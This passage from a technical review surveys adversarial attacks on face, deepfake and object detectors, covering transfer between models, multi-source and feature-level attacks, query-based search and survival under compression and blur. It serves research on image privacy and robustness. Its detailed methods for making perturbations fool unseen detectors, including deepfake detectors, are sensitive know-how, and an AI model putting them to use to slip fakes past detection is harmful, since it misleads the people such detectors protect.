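Mamede and colleagues isolated the effect of each factor by keeping the others fixed. To measure the effect of the backbone, for example, they took all sources with one combination of pretraining and training data and all targets with another, then compared the pairs that shared a backbone with the pairs that didn't. They repeated this for every combination and averaged the differences. The table gives the gain in success rate in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

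| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 (18.88–25.80) | 13.48 (9.71–17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58–11.20) | 21.25 (16.42–26.09) |
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68–4.70) | 19.03 (14.60–23.46) |
| Architecture family | 3.73 (1.70–5.77) | 7.12 (4.35–9.88) |

The last row compares convolutional networks with transformers and leaves out pairs with the same backbone. Every kind of resemblance helped both attacks, but the backbone mattered most for AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data mattered most for CW-EOT. The order held when Mamede and colleagues removed any one backbone or training set from the analysis.

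They suggest that a shared backbone makes two detectors sensitive to similar small changes, while shared training data lead them to rely on the same fragile cues. If so, an attack that closely follows the source detector's gradient would benefit most from a shared backbone. Random shifts and rotations would average out some of the fine detail that depends on the backbone, leaving a perturbation aimed at cues learned from the data. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by measuring gradients or features.

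Overlapping training data did not always help attacks transfer. Under CW-EOT, perturbations transferred 24% to 34% of the time between detectors trained on all four kinds of fakes and those trained on swapped, re-enacted or synthetic faces. Between the detectors trained on all four kinds and those trained on edited faces, they transferred only 13% to 14% of the time, although the combined training set contained those photos too.

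The averages also don't show that different sources can succeed on different images. Suppose ten sources each fool a target on a different tenth of the images. The mean success rate is 10%, but an attacker who could choose the right source for each image would always succeed. The oracle test described earlier chooses the source using the target's own scores, and it succeeded 64.48% of the time even without sources that shared the target's backbone or full training data. CW-EOT alone reached 62.59%, more than three times its average for a single source.

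These upper bounds assume feedback from the target, but not much. With those sources excluded, each image had 60 or 80 altered versions, depending on the target. An attacker who saw only the target's verdicts could submit these versions one by one until one passed, and would match the oracle exactly. Without queries, the attacker has to pick one version in advance and should expect a result closer to the average.

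The percentages may depend on how good the detectors are. On a mixture of all four kinds of fakes, the detectors ranked a random fake above a random genuine image only 75.3% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. A weak detector may catch many fakes only narrowly, and an attack can easily reverse those decisions. The study also trained each detector only once, so it can't show how much the results would vary between runs.

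### Architecture or training data?

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined a similar question for face recognition and concluded that knowing the architecture helps an attacker far more than knowing the training data. It tested five recognition networks, each trained to identify the same 100 people. One attack could change any pixel value in the photo by up to 8 out of 255. The other three covered part of the face with digitally added eyeglass frames, stickers or a patterned face mask, with no limit on the colours. The table gives the share of test photos that the networks misidentified, averaged over the five networks.

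| Attack | Knows neither | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photo | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Eyeglass frames | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |

Knowledge of the training data added between 1 and 8 points to the success rate, and knowledge of the architecture added between 15 and 44. The one exception was the whole-photo attack on ArcFace50, which succeeded 87% of the time with no knowledge and 81% with knowledge of the architecture. The test had only 100 photos, so the six-photo difference could be chance. The attacker without knowledge also used the four other networks together as the source, including a smaller and a larger version of ArcFace50.

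The result agrees with Mamede and colleagues' figures for AutoAttack but seems to conflict with those for CW-EOT, where training data mattered more than the backbone. Much of the conflict comes from what each study varied. Tong and colleagues started every network from published weights for its architecture, so an attacker who "knew the architecture" had a source model that shared the target's pretraining as well as its backbone. In Mamede and colleagues' study of deepfake detectors, the gains from these two factors add up to about 32 points for AutoAttack and 35 for CW-EOT. The combined gain may not equal the sum, but both sums are well above the gain from training data.

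The studies also meant different things by "unknown training data". Mamede and colleagues meant a different kind of fake, while Tong and colleagues meant other photos of the same 100 people from the same collection. Those photos would teach a network nearly the same features, so Tong and colleagues' comparison was bound to make training data look less important.

The results for face detectors are ambiguous in the same way. Perturbations transferred well among the three detectors with VGG16 backbones, but if all three started from the same published VGG16 weights, we can't tell how much of the transfer came from the shared pretraining and how much from the shared architecture.

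Architecture alone doesn't reliably predict whether an attack will transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations transferred unusually well within some families of image classifiers, such as from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201, but concluded that an attacker can't depend on architectural similarity when the target is unknown.

### When only the crop differs

An attacker who knows a network's architecture and weights can still fail if the network receives a different image from the one the attacker expected. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker full knowledge of the recognition network, a version of ArcFace, and varied only how the photo was prepared. They used seven face detectors to crop 3,000 photos of 300 celebrities.

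The table gives the success rates of LowKey, one of the three attacks, for four of the face detectors. The attack succeeds if the system no longer matches the altered photo to its owner.

| Detector assumed by the attacker | System uses MTCNN | OpenCV | MediaPipe | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 95% | 99% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 95% | 92% |
| MediaPipe | 57% | 22% | 100% | 54% |
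| RetinaFace | 100% | 64% | 96% | 100% |

In the worst case, the attacker lost 78 points by guessing wrong about the face detector. A different crop shifts and rescales the perturbation before the network processes it, and even small changes of this kind can disrupt fine patterns. For example, if a pattern alternates between brighter and darker pixels, shifting it by one pixel inverts it, giving a cosine similarity of −1 between the two versions.

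The success rates exaggerate some of the differences, because Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each system. A perturbation computed for MTCNN's crop lowered the similarity between the altered photo and the original to 0.39 with OpenCV's crop and 0.57 with MediaPipe's. Although similarity fell further with OpenCV's crop, the attack succeeded less often there (66% compared with 95%), so the OpenCV system must accept matches at a lower similarity.

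The attack still weakens considerably when measured by similarity. With the expected crop, it lowered the similarity from 1 to −0.58. With RetinaFace's crop, which resembles MTCNN's, it achieved about 64% of that shift, and with MediaPipe's about 27%. However, the overlap between the crops is a poor predictor of how much the attack weakens. For attacks that assumed the detector Centerface, it explained only 15% of the variation.

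In Croft and colleagues' tests, the resizing method hardly mattered, except that one attack worked badly whenever the attacker assumed nearest-neighbour resizing. This seems to contradict the FaceShield results, where the resizing method determined whether an attack on MTCNN worked. The results probably differ because Croft and colleagues smoothed the image before shrinking it wherever the method allowed. With smoothing, bilinear resizing averages over many pixels, as area resizing does, and gives nearly the same result. The FaceShield tests included a bilinear method that used only a few pixels.

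In all these tests, Croft and colleagues cropped the altered photo with the box the detector had found in the original. A real system would run its detector on the altered photo. When they did this with MTCNN, the perturbation, designed only to fool the recogniser, also moved the detector's box slightly. The new boxes had an average IoU of 0.93 to 0.94 with the old ones. This small shift raised the similarity under LowKey from −0.58 to −0.30, even though the attacker knew the detector, the resizing method and the recognition network.

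## How do attackers make a perturbation work on a detector they have never seen?

A perturbation computed on one face detector loses much of its effect on another because it partly depends on details specific to the first. An attacker without the target's weights can try to reduce this dependence by computing the perturbation on several detectors together, smoothing or randomising the gradient, or disturbing internal features that many detectors share. An attacker who can query the target can also improve the perturbation by trial and error.

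### Several sources at once

For their 2019 black-box attack, Li and colleagues took the objective of their white-box attack, which rises as a detector misses faces and reports false ones, and added it up over K known detectors:

maximise L₁(z) + L₂(z) + … + L_K(z), subject to ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε.

The gradient of this sum is the sum of the detectors' gradients. The part the gradients share grows in proportion to the number of detectors, while the parts specific to each detector add up more slowly.

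Suppose each source's gradient has one unit along a direction that all detectors share and three units along a private direction, perpendicular to the shared one and to every other detector's private direction. The sum of K such gradients has K units along the shared direction. The private parts are perpendicular to one another, so together they have a length of only 3√K. The cosine between the sum and the shared direction is therefore

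K / √(K² + 9K) = √(K / (K + 9)),

which is 0.32 for one source, 0.43 for two and 0.55 for four.

If the target's gradient has the same make-up as the sources' gradients, its cosine with the shared direction is 0.32. The share of the white-box effect that transfers is the product of this cosine and the perturbation's cosine with the shared direction. That share is 10% with one source, 13% with two and 18% with four. Even with unlimited sources, it could not exceed 32%, because the rest of the target's gradient is specific to that detector.

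The attack also weakens on the sources themselves. In the example, a step along the summed gradient has 74% of the white-box effect on each source when there are two, and 57% when there are four.

Adding a source similar to the others helps little. If two sources had the same private direction, the cosine would stay at 0.32, as if the attacker had used only one. A source with a much longer gradient than the others also reduces the benefit, because it dominates the sum. If one of two sources has a gradient ten times as long as the other's, the cosine is 0.34 instead of 0.43. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that multiplies each source's loss by a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. An attacker can use the weights to stop one source from dominating.

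### The black-box test on face detectors

Li and colleagues used the four detectors from their white-box tests as sources. For comparison, they adapted SSOD, which only lowers the scores of true detections. SSOD can't optimise for several detectors jointly, so they computed a separate perturbation on each source and summed the four. The table gives the data utility quality (DUQ) of three detectors that neither attack had used.

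| Unseen detector | Clean | SSOD, four sources | Li and colleagues, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.87 | 0.57 | −1.72 |
| SSH, VGG16 | 0.93 | 0.65 | −0.26 |
| SSH, ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.66 | −0.47 |

DUQ stayed above zero on every other detector in the study when the perturbation was made using one source detector. When it was made using four, false detections outnumbered true ones on all three unseen detectors.

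Like other negative DUQ scores, these don't show how many faces the attack hid. But DUQ can't exceed the share of faces found, so from the SSOD scores, the three detectors must still have found at least 57%, 65% and 66% of the faces after that attack.

Unlike SSOD, Li and colleagues' attack was optimised for all the sources jointly and has an objective that rewards false detections. Because DUQ penalises false detections without limit, the difference in objective alone could account for much of the gap between the two attacks.

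The four-source perturbation was also more visible. The altered images had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.91 to the originals, compared with 0.95 for SSOD and 0.96 to 0.98 for the single-source attacks. The search stops early only when it has hidden every face, which presumably takes more steps with four detectors than with one. A larger change to the image would disturb other detectors more, whatever its pattern, so some of the improved transfer may come from the size of the change rather than the extra sources.

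Each of the three targets shared a backbone with at least one source detector. The Faster R-CNN target, whose performance fell the most, also shared its design with two of the sources, while no source used the SSH design.

As in the worked example, the attack became weaker on most of the detectors used to compute it. DUQ was −5.69 on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101, compared with −7.98 when that detector was the only source. It was −14.14 on PyramidBox, compared with −19.18, and −6.37 on S³FD, compared with −9.40. Faster R-CNN with VGG16 hardly changed, at −4.94.

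### Does adding sources help?

Li and colleagues' test can't measure the gain from each added source, because they did not attack the same three targets with one, then two, then three sources. Nguyen and colleagues made such a comparison on general object detectors, with an attack called EBAD. They computed one set of images with two sources, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and another with four, adding the single-stage detectors SSD and FCOS. The attack could change each colour value by up to 10 out of 255, and could use feedback from another detector, RetinaNet, while it ran. Nguyen and colleagues then tested other detectors on the 5,000 altered photos. The table shows the percentage of its mean average precision that each detector lost.

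| Target | Random noise | Two sources | Four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 |
| Libra R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 5.2 | 19.8 | 27.6 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNetV2 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| RTMDet-X | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

Perturbations made with four sources were more effective against every unseen detector than those made with two. The two added sources were also of new types, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using more sources and how much came from using more varied ones.

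The damage was still modest, especially on the three newer designs at the bottom of the table. Grounding DINO lost 6.1% under the four-source attack, compared with 2.5% under random noise of the same strength. The damage was also small when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the four sources, all older convolutional detectors, with YOLOv3 and GLIP, a newer detector trained on text as well as images. RTMDet-X lost 7.1% and Grounding DINO 4.9%. They suggest that newer detectors resist better because of their architectures and larger training sets, but they did not test which of these matters.

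Precision fell more on small objects than on large ones. Under the four-source attack, Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 lost 33% of its precision on objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels and 21% on those larger than 96 × 96. If the same is true of faces, those in the background of a photo, which are usually small, should be easier to hide.

Using several source models also means that an attacker who can't query the target doesn't have to rely on just one. The choice of source model mattered a lot in Mamede and colleagues' study of deepfake detectors.

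### Momentum and random changes to the image

Even with one source, an attacker can try to follow its gradient less slavishly. The basic sign-based attack described earlier uses only the gradient at the current image, so it climbs small peaks in the loss surface that other detectors may lack. Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients too. If x_t is the image after t steps, L the objective that the attacker wants to raise and α the step size, the update is:

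g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇L(x_t) / ‖∇L(x_t)‖₁,
x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}).

Here μ sets how quickly the influence of old gradients decays. Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a gradient's entries, gives every gradient the same overall size, so one large gradient can't outweigh the rest.

Suppose μ is 0.5 and a pixel's normalised gradient is 2, 2 and −1 in three successive steps. The basic attack brightens the pixel twice and then darkens it. With momentum, the running total is 2, then 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3, then 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. The total stays positive, so the attack brightens the pixel all three times.

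A variant named after Yurii Nesterov computes the gradient at x_t + α · μ · g_t, which is roughly where momentum would carry the image next. This lets the attack adjust its direction before it overshoots.

Random input changes address a different weakness. A perturbation may work only if every pixel lands exactly where the source detector expects it. To prevent this, the attacker applies a random transformation T, such as a slight resizing with padding, before computing each gradient:

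g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇L(T(x_t)) / ‖∇L(T(x_t))‖₁.

T changes at every step, so only patterns that work at many sizes and positions keep accumulating.

Zhu and colleagues adapted all these methods to face detectors in FacePoison, their 2024 attack. Momentum weakens the attack when the attacker knows the detector, as random input changes did in the white-box tests. Adding momentum raised S³FD's F1-score under attack from 1.6% to 13.3%, and the Nesterov variant raised it to 13.6%.

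The strongest version of FacePoison recovers most of this loss by averaging. At each of its ten steps, it makes ten copies of the image, adds random noise to them, and randomly strengthens or weakens different spatial frequencies (coarse and fine patterns). It also averages gradients to steady the direction of its steps.

Zhu and colleagues published transfer results only for this strongest version, so the separate contributions of momentum and random input changes are unknown.

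### Attacking features instead of scores

Detectors often share a backbone even when their final layers differ, so *TransRPN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021) attacks the features. It targets general object detectors and uses only the region proposal network, the first stage of Faster R-CNN, as its source. The researchers expected this network's weaknesses to be widespread because it scores anchors in a single pass, much as single-stage detectors do.

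Let f_i be the source's features at layer i for the original image, and f′_i the features for the altered one. The attack minimises the average cosine similarity over three layers:

L = (1/3) · Σ_i (f_i · f′_i) / (‖f_i‖ · ‖f′_i‖).

If a layer had only two features, with the values (3, 4), changing them to (4, −3) would reduce their cosine similarity with the original values from 1 to 0. Halving both values would leave it at 1, so the attack has to change the pattern of the features, not just weaken them. The attack doesn't need boxes, labels or scores.

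The gradient is zero at the start because the algorithm begins with the unaltered image, where the cosine is already at its maximum. Rounding errors probably get the attack moving, since taking the sign turns even a minute gradient into a full step. A small random change to the image at the start would also get it moving, without relying on rounding errors.

Li, Chang and colleagues ran several versions of the attack on 1,000 photos from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They computed the perturbations on a proposal network with VGG16, using a momentum factor of 0.5 and up to 20 steps, and changed each colour value by at most 15 out of 255. The scores are mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5.

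| What the attack disturbs | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | SSD, VGG16 | SSD, ResNet-50 | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Random noise only | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Confidence scores | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Box positions and sizes | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Features | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
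| Features and confidence scores | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Features, with random input changes | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Every version of the attack succeeded almost completely on Faster R-CNN with VGG16, which contains the kind of proposal network the attack was built on. On the other detectors, the attack on confidence scores did little, while the attack on features reduced detection to almost nothing in most cases. This is the clearest evidence that the choice of objective affects transfer, because the source, the photos and the limit on the perturbation were the same. It may also explain why single-source transfer was so weak in the 2019 study of face detectors, where the attack targeted the final scores.

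Adding the confidence scores back to the feature objective made transfer worse. Li, Chang and colleagues explain that the confidence objective takes up part of the gradient and biases it towards the source detector's architecture.

Random input changes also made transfer worse here, although they help against image classifiers. The paper attributes this to detection being a more complicated task. A simpler explanation is that the attack needed more than 20 steps, since the random changes weakened it even on Faster R-CNN with VGG16, from 0.00 to 0.03. Either way, the result shows that a technique that works for classifiers may not carry over to detectors.

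VGG16 was the best source network for making perturbations, as it was for face detectors. When the attack used a proposal network with ResNet-50, SSD with the same backbone still scored 0.31, compared with 0.16 under the VGG16 attack, so sharing a backbone didn't make up for a poor source. Li, Chang and colleagues suspect that ResNet's skip connections, which let signals bypass some of its layers, make its gradients less general.

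Not every attack on features transfers well. Dispersion reduction, an older method, perturbs an image to make its feature map more uniform. On small versions of the COCO photos, it lowered the precision of Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 from 0.28 to 0.18 after 1,000 steps, while TransRPN lowered it to 0.03 in at most 20. But dispersion reduction computed its perturbations on an image classifier, so the two methods differed in source model as well as objective. UEA, which trains a generator to produce the perturbation, lowered the precision of SSD with VGG16 from 0.68 to 0.20, slightly better than TransRPN's 0.26.

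### How FacePoison chooses which features to disturb

TransRPN pushes all the features of a layer away from their original pattern. FacePoison first estimates which features matter, and then concentrates on those. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Run the source detector on the clean image and record the features h_K of the deepest layer under attack.
2. Run it on the altered image, and compute the cosine similarity between h_K and the new features h′_K. This stands in for the detector's real training loss, which differs between designs.
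3. Compute the gradient of this similarity with respect to the features at each of three layers. The result is an importance map M_i, which has a large positive value wherever a feature helps to preserve the original pattern.
4. Repeat the calculation for 30 copies of the image with random pixels blacked out, and average the maps to remove noise specific to the source.
5. Change the image to minimise Σ_i α_i · (M_i · h′_i), where the weights α_i are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 from the shallowest layer to the deepest.

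For example, a layer might have two features with values 4 and 1 and importance 0.5 and −0.2. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. If the attack changes the features to 1 and 3, the sum falls to −0.1, because the feature with positive importance has shrunk and the one that worked against the original pattern has grown.

Blacking out pixels also avoids the zero gradient that TransRPN has at the start, because a masked copy never has exactly the same features as the clean image. The paper gives the probability of blacking out a pixel as 0.9, which would erase most of the photo, so 0.9 may instead be the share of pixels the method keeps.

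Zhu and colleagues also attacked each layer separately. The table gives the F1-scores in per cent, with the same detector as source and target.

| Layer attacked | RetinaFace | YOLO5Face | PyramidBox | S³FD | DSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 61.9 | 57.2 | 87.2 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.7 | 15.7 | 67.2 | 84.8 |
| Deepest | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| All three | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

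Nearly all of the attack's effect comes from the deepest layer. Only DSFD clearly benefits from attacking all three layers, and attacking the shallowest layer alone has no effect on S³FD or DSFD. Since this is a white-box test, it doesn't show which layer is best for transfer. A deep layer is closer to the detector's decision, but it may also have more features specific to that detector. Repeating the test with one detector as the source and another as the target would settle this.

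FacePoison appears to transfer less well across backbones than TransRPN. With a VGG16 source, TransRPN lowered the score of a YOLOv3 detector with MobileNet from 0.40 to 0.05, while RetinaFace, also with MobileNet, kept an F1-score of at least 66.9% under FacePoison. The tasks and measures differ, and FacePoison could change each colour value by only 8, compared with 15 for TransRPN. Zheng and colleagues compared attacks on image classifiers and found that methods aimed at semantically meaningful features generally need a larger perturbation to stay effective. The limit of 8 may therefore weaken FacePoison more than it would weaken other attacks.

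### Transfer methods of 2025 and 2026

Some recent work applies the same idea to detectors built on transformers. DETR, the first of these, passes the backbone's features to an encoder that uses attention, which calculates how strongly each part of the image should influence every other part. The attack in *Corrupting Attention* (2026) distorts these attention values directly, without using the detector's own loss. Its perturbations transferred better than those of earlier attacks in both directions between DETR and DINO, a later transformer detector.

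An attack on an internal component can only transfer to detectors with a similar component. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) used losses that DETR computes at its intermediate layers. The resulting perturbations worked on other versions of DETR but only weakly on Faster R-CNN, whose losses are very different.

*Corrupting Attention* also states that attacks designed for convolutional detectors transfer poorly to transformers. But in the results of Nguyen and colleagues, attacks built on four convolutional source models cut DETR's precision by 25.5%, slightly more than that of Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101. That version of DETR has a convolutional backbone, ResNet-50, which two of the source models also use. GLIP, whose Swin backbone is a transformer, lost between 6% and 14% of its precision. The type of backbone may matter more than whether a transformer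 follows it.

Backbones also matter in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), where perturbations transferred between models with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and even between object detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel). Their detailed effects differed from model to model, however, and the paper uses these differences to recognise attacked images.

Much of the other work deals with adversarial patches. According to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), attackers can train a patch on an ensemble of diverse detectors to make it transfer, but patches trained on low-resolution photos usually do badly in high-resolution road scenes. How well patches transfer between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN evidently depends on the attack method. In *AdvSerial*, a patch computed on YOLOv5 fooled YOLOv2 87% of the time,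 but patches from YOLO detectors fooled Faster R-CNN at most 30% of the time. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), by contrast, patches transferred successfully from YOLO detectors to Faster R-CNN and in the other direction.

All of this work concerns pedestrians, road scenes or everyday objects. Whether the new methods would improve transfer between face detectors remains untested.

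### Querying the target

An attacker who can query the target detector doesn't have to rely on its resemblance to a source model. But the detector returns only the boxes that survive non-maximum suppression, so the attacker can't see the near-duplicates that would replace a box the attack removes.

An attacker can estimate the gradient by making small random changes to the image and measuring how the detector's scores change, but this works badly for large images. After trying q random directions in an image with n colour values, the attacker's best estimate has a cosine similarity of about √(q/n) with the true gradient. For a 640 × 640 photo and 4,000 queries, the similarity is about 0.06, and the attacker has used all 4,000 queries on a single step.

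Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, avoided gradients altogether. They described their method as the first query attack on object detectors. It searches at random, in the following way:

1. Query the target with the original photo, and use its boxes to find the areas where objects are likely to be. Restrict the search to those areas.
2. Pick a random square and give it a uniform perturbation. At first, the square covers 5% of the image, about 124 × 124 pixels in a 640 × 480 photo, and it shrinks as the search goes on.
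3. Reverse the sign of the perturbation in half the square, which produces two rectangles with opposite changes. Liang and colleagues had noticed that a detector is more likely to break up an object into wrong boxes when neighbouring parts carry different noise.
4. Do this in up to four places at once in the early rounds, and in one place later.
5. Query the target again. Keep the change if the remaining boxes overlap less with the real objects, or if their scores have dropped, and otherwise discard it.

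The attack can change each colour value by up to 5% of its range, or about 13 out of 255. With at most 4,000 queries per photo, it lowered the mean average precision of Faster R-CNN from 0.51 to 0.21, using 3,331 queries on average. NES, which estimates gradients, lowered it only to 0.49. Most of the improvement came from random search, since using simple squares anywhere in the image lowered the score to 0.28.

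Liang and colleagues also compared their method with three transfer attacks that used gradients from Faster R-CNN: dispersion reduction, DI-FGSM and TI-FGSM. DI-FGSM makes random changes to the input, and TI-FGSM makes the perturbation less sensitive to shifts in position. The table gives the mean average precision of four detectors on 100 COCO photos.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | YOLOv3 | FCOS |
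|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Dispersion reduction, from Faster R-CNN | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| DI-FGSM, from Faster R-CNN | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| TI-FGSM, from Faster R-CNN | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Queries to Faster R-CNN, then transfer | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Queries to each target itself | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Gradient transfer left ATSS, an anchor-based detector with an improved training method, with a score of 0.39 to 0.51. The paper compares this with 0.30 for the query attack, but that figure comes from perturbations found by querying Faster R-CNN and then applied to ATSS. Querying ATSS directly lowered its score to 0.20, so direct access helps an attacker more than the paper's comparison suggests.

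The transferred query perturbations did much less damage to Faster R-CNN than the gradient attacks did, but more to every other detector. On YOLOv3, they did slightly better than perturbations found by querying YOLOv3 directly. They probably transfer better than the gradient attacks because the search builds them from large rectangles, whereas a gradient attack can exploit fine detail that only the source detector responds to.

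The three gradient attacks were weak baselines, so this doesn't establish that queries always beat transfer. TransRPN, which attacks features with a different objective, reduced another YOLOv3 detector to 0.05 without any queries. The two studies used different versions of YOLOv3, and Liang and colleagues' score is stricter because it also averages over higher IoU thresholds, so it is unclear which attack would work better under the same conditions.

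Queries are also expensive. Protecting 1,000 photos at 3,331 queries each would take 3.3 million queries, or about $8,000 at the $2,400 per million quoted earlier for a commercial image filter. Nguyen and colleagues regard attacks that need 5,000 to 100,000 queries as impractical, because a provider could easily notice so many repeated requests. They allowed at most ten queries in their tests, and with so few, feedback from the target hardly mattered. EBAD, using Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as sources, reduced Faster R-CNN's precision by 23.6% after one query and 22.6% after ten.

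Combining queries with a source model seems more promising. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks using a classifier's scores needed fewer queries and smaller changes when a source model guided them. Limiting the search to fewer pixels can also make it more efficient. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) look for a minimal set of pixels that is enough for a given detection and change only those. Their tool, BlackCAtt, needs only the position and label of each box. When it also had access to confidence scores and guided an existing random-search attack, the attack changed 7.2% of the image instead of 98.7%, with a similar success rate.

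There appears to be no published study of query attacks on face detectors. The closest is *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019), which attacks a face recogniser using only its final answers. Its evolutionary method starts with an altered photo that already fools the recogniser, tries random changes, and keeps those that bring the photo closer to the original while still fooling the recogniser. It increasingly favours the kinds of changes that have worked before, and it searches a simplified version of the image to use fewer queries.

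The same procedure could in principle hide a face from a detector. In a portrait of one person, the attacker would only need to know whether the detector still returns a box around the face, which even an app without scores reveals. A group photo would be harder, because every face would have to stay hidden as the attacker moved the photo closer to the original. The number of queries needed in either case is unknown. The only figures for a cloud service that returns boxes and scores come from general object detectors.

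## Do the attacks survive compression, printing and cameras?

A detector rarely receives a perturbed photo exactly as the attacker saved it. Websites compress and resize uploads, and a printed pattern reaches the detector only through a camera. These changes can destroy a perturbation even when the attacker knows the detector's weights.

### Compression, noise and blur

In their 2019 study, Li and colleagues altered images with their white-box attack, processed them in three ways and then ran the four detectors on them. JPEG compression at quality settings from 100 down to 60 made no difference to detection in clean images but gradually weakened the attack. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 10 out of 255 also weakened it slowly. Blur weakened it most, and once the blur's standard deviation exceeded 2 pixels, the perturbations had almost no effect.

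Perturbations against the two VGG16 detectors withstood compression better than those against the two ResNet detectors. The paper suggests that the ResNet detectors are more robust, but PyramidBox, one of the two, had the worst score of all before compression. Perturbations computed on VGG16 may instead contain coarser patterns, which would also help explain why they transferred better. Nobody has checked this on these detectors.

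FacePoison, the 2024 attack on backbone features, was more durable. When Zhu and colleagues compressed its images to quality 50, the detectors' F1-scores stayed around 10%. Shrinking the images to as little as half their width and height changed the results only slightly. The team also simulated Facebook's and Twitter's image processing on their own computers, because the platforms limit uploads. The table gives F1-scores in per cent.

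| Images | RetinaFace | YOLO5Face | PyramidBox | S³FD | DSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.0 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| Attacked | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Attacked, simulated Facebook | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Attacked, simulated Twitter | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

The platforms' processing cost the attack about one point at most, whereas a network trained to remove perturbations restored much of the detectors' accuracy.

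Several differences could explain why FacePoison held up better than the 2019 attack. It allows larger changes to each colour value. It also adds noise and varies the image's frequencies while computing the perturbation, which favours patterns that tolerate such changes. The blur in its tests was probably milder too. Zhu and colleagues give only the size of the blurring window, 3 or 5 pixels. With the default settings of OpenCV, the image library they used for compression, a 5-pixel window gives a standard deviation of about 1.1, well below the point at which the 2019 attack failed.

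### Why fine patterns disappear first

JPEG splits a photo into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represents each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform shade to something like a fine chequerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, because people notice the loss of fine detail less.

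At quality 50, JPEG's standard table for brightness has a step of 11 for one of the coarsest patterns and 99 for the finest. If a perturbation adds 20 units of each pattern to a block that contained neither, 20/11 rounds to 2 for the coarse pattern, and the decoder restores 2 × 11 = 22 units. The fine pattern is lost because 20/99 rounds to 0.

The finest pattern would need at least 50 units to survive. Changing every pixel in a block by 1.8, the typical change in the 2019 attack, can add at most 8 × 1.8 ≈ 14 units to any one pattern, while a change of 8, FacePoison's limit, can add up to 64. In a real photo the pattern usually has some strength already, and a small addition may tip it over a rounding boundary. Still, the calculation may explain a result that puzzled researchers in 2016. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* found that JPEG could reverse small perturbations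 on an image classifier but not larger ones, even though the larger ones were barely visible.

Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *MetaCloak-JPEG* that JPEG compression at quality 50 preserved at least 95% of the energy in coarse patterns, compared with 56.5% in fine ones.

Compression also adds its own errors, so the compressed image may still differ noticeably from the original. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined perturbations meant to disrupt image generators. Before compression, the changes in colour values clustered around two peaks. JPEG compression at quality 25 largely removed this adversarial pattern, leaving changes that formed a single bell curve, as random errors would.

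Blur weakens fine patterns in a similar way. With the 5 × 5 window of the 2019 test and a standard deviation of 2, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep about 5% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 32 pixels keep 97%. Noise removes nothing and has little effect of its own, which probably explains why the attack faded so slowly under noise.

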